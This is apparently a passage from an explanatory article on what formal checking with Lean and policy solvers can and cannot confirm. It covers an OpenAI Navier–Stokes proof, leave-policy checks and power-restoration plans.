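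### What a Lean proof covers

Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement expresses the problem the mathematicians wanted to solve. OpenAI's best-known result, published in September, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI claims that a fluid that starts in a smooth state can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in finite time. If the formal definition of a smooth state had accidentally allowed a rough one, Lean could have accepted a correct proof of a much less interesting theorem.

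No such mistake has come to light, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI suggests its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, this failure is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The formal statement has to be faithful, but the formal proof can differ freely from the written one. A translator that silently repairs an error in the argument even helps mathematicians, whereas the same correction would invalidate a check of a chain of thought. But someone who wants to understand the solution will read the paper, and Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

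Lean also cannot show that a result is new or important, as *Techno-Science* points out. It does not test how the model found the proof either, and OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

### Why rules and theorems suit formal checking

In both business and mathematics, somebody has the authority to set the premises. A bank chooses the credit score it requires, so it cannot be wrong about that requirement in the way a chemist can be wrong about the weight of a molecule. Mathematicians likewise choose their definitions. The facts about a particular customer or employee may still be wrong, and the service would not detect that an employee had misstated their hours.

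In both fields, people also have relatively little to review. Experts can spend a week reviewing the translation of a leave policy into logic because the company will use it to check thousands of answers. A theorem's statement and definitions are usually much shorter than its proof, so a mathematician can confirm what they mean and use Lean to check the proof. By contrast, reviewing the translation of a single piece of advice might take as long as reviewing the advice itself.

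A policy's conclusions are also meant to follow strictly from its rules. If the policy lists all its exceptions, an employee who meets the conditions is eligible, whatever else is true of them. But some conditions depend on judgment. AWS's sample document includes conditions about an employee's performance, and a solver can use the value "satisfactory" but cannot judge whether the employee's work was satisfactory.

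Finally, leaving a correct answer unconfirmed often does little harm. A manager can look at the employee's question the next day, and a theorem can go unformalized for years.

Suppose the same employee asks whether to take three months of leave to care for their father. The policy may determine whether they are eligible and how long they can be away, but no document can settle whether the father will need more help next year or whether the absence will make the employee miss a promotion. If the employee's sister then offers to move in with him, the best advice may change even though every earlier statement was true. A checker could confirm the two points about the policy, and the employee might take this as approval of the whole recommendation.

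Plans also combine parts that software can check with parts it can't. Software can usefully test whether a plan for restoring electricity follows the company's safety rules, but it cannot deduce from those rules that the roads will be clear or that the spare transformer will work. The robot-planning tasks on which VeryTrace did well avoided this difficulty because each problem stated everything the robot would encounter. Waiting for an expert to review an unconfirmed plan can also prolong a real power cut.

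Success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well formal checking will work elsewhere. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the models' rapid progress in mathematics partly to its precise rules and its right or wrong answers, which let models learn from their mistakes. Those features also make Lean useful in mathematics, but advice about a sick parent lacks them.
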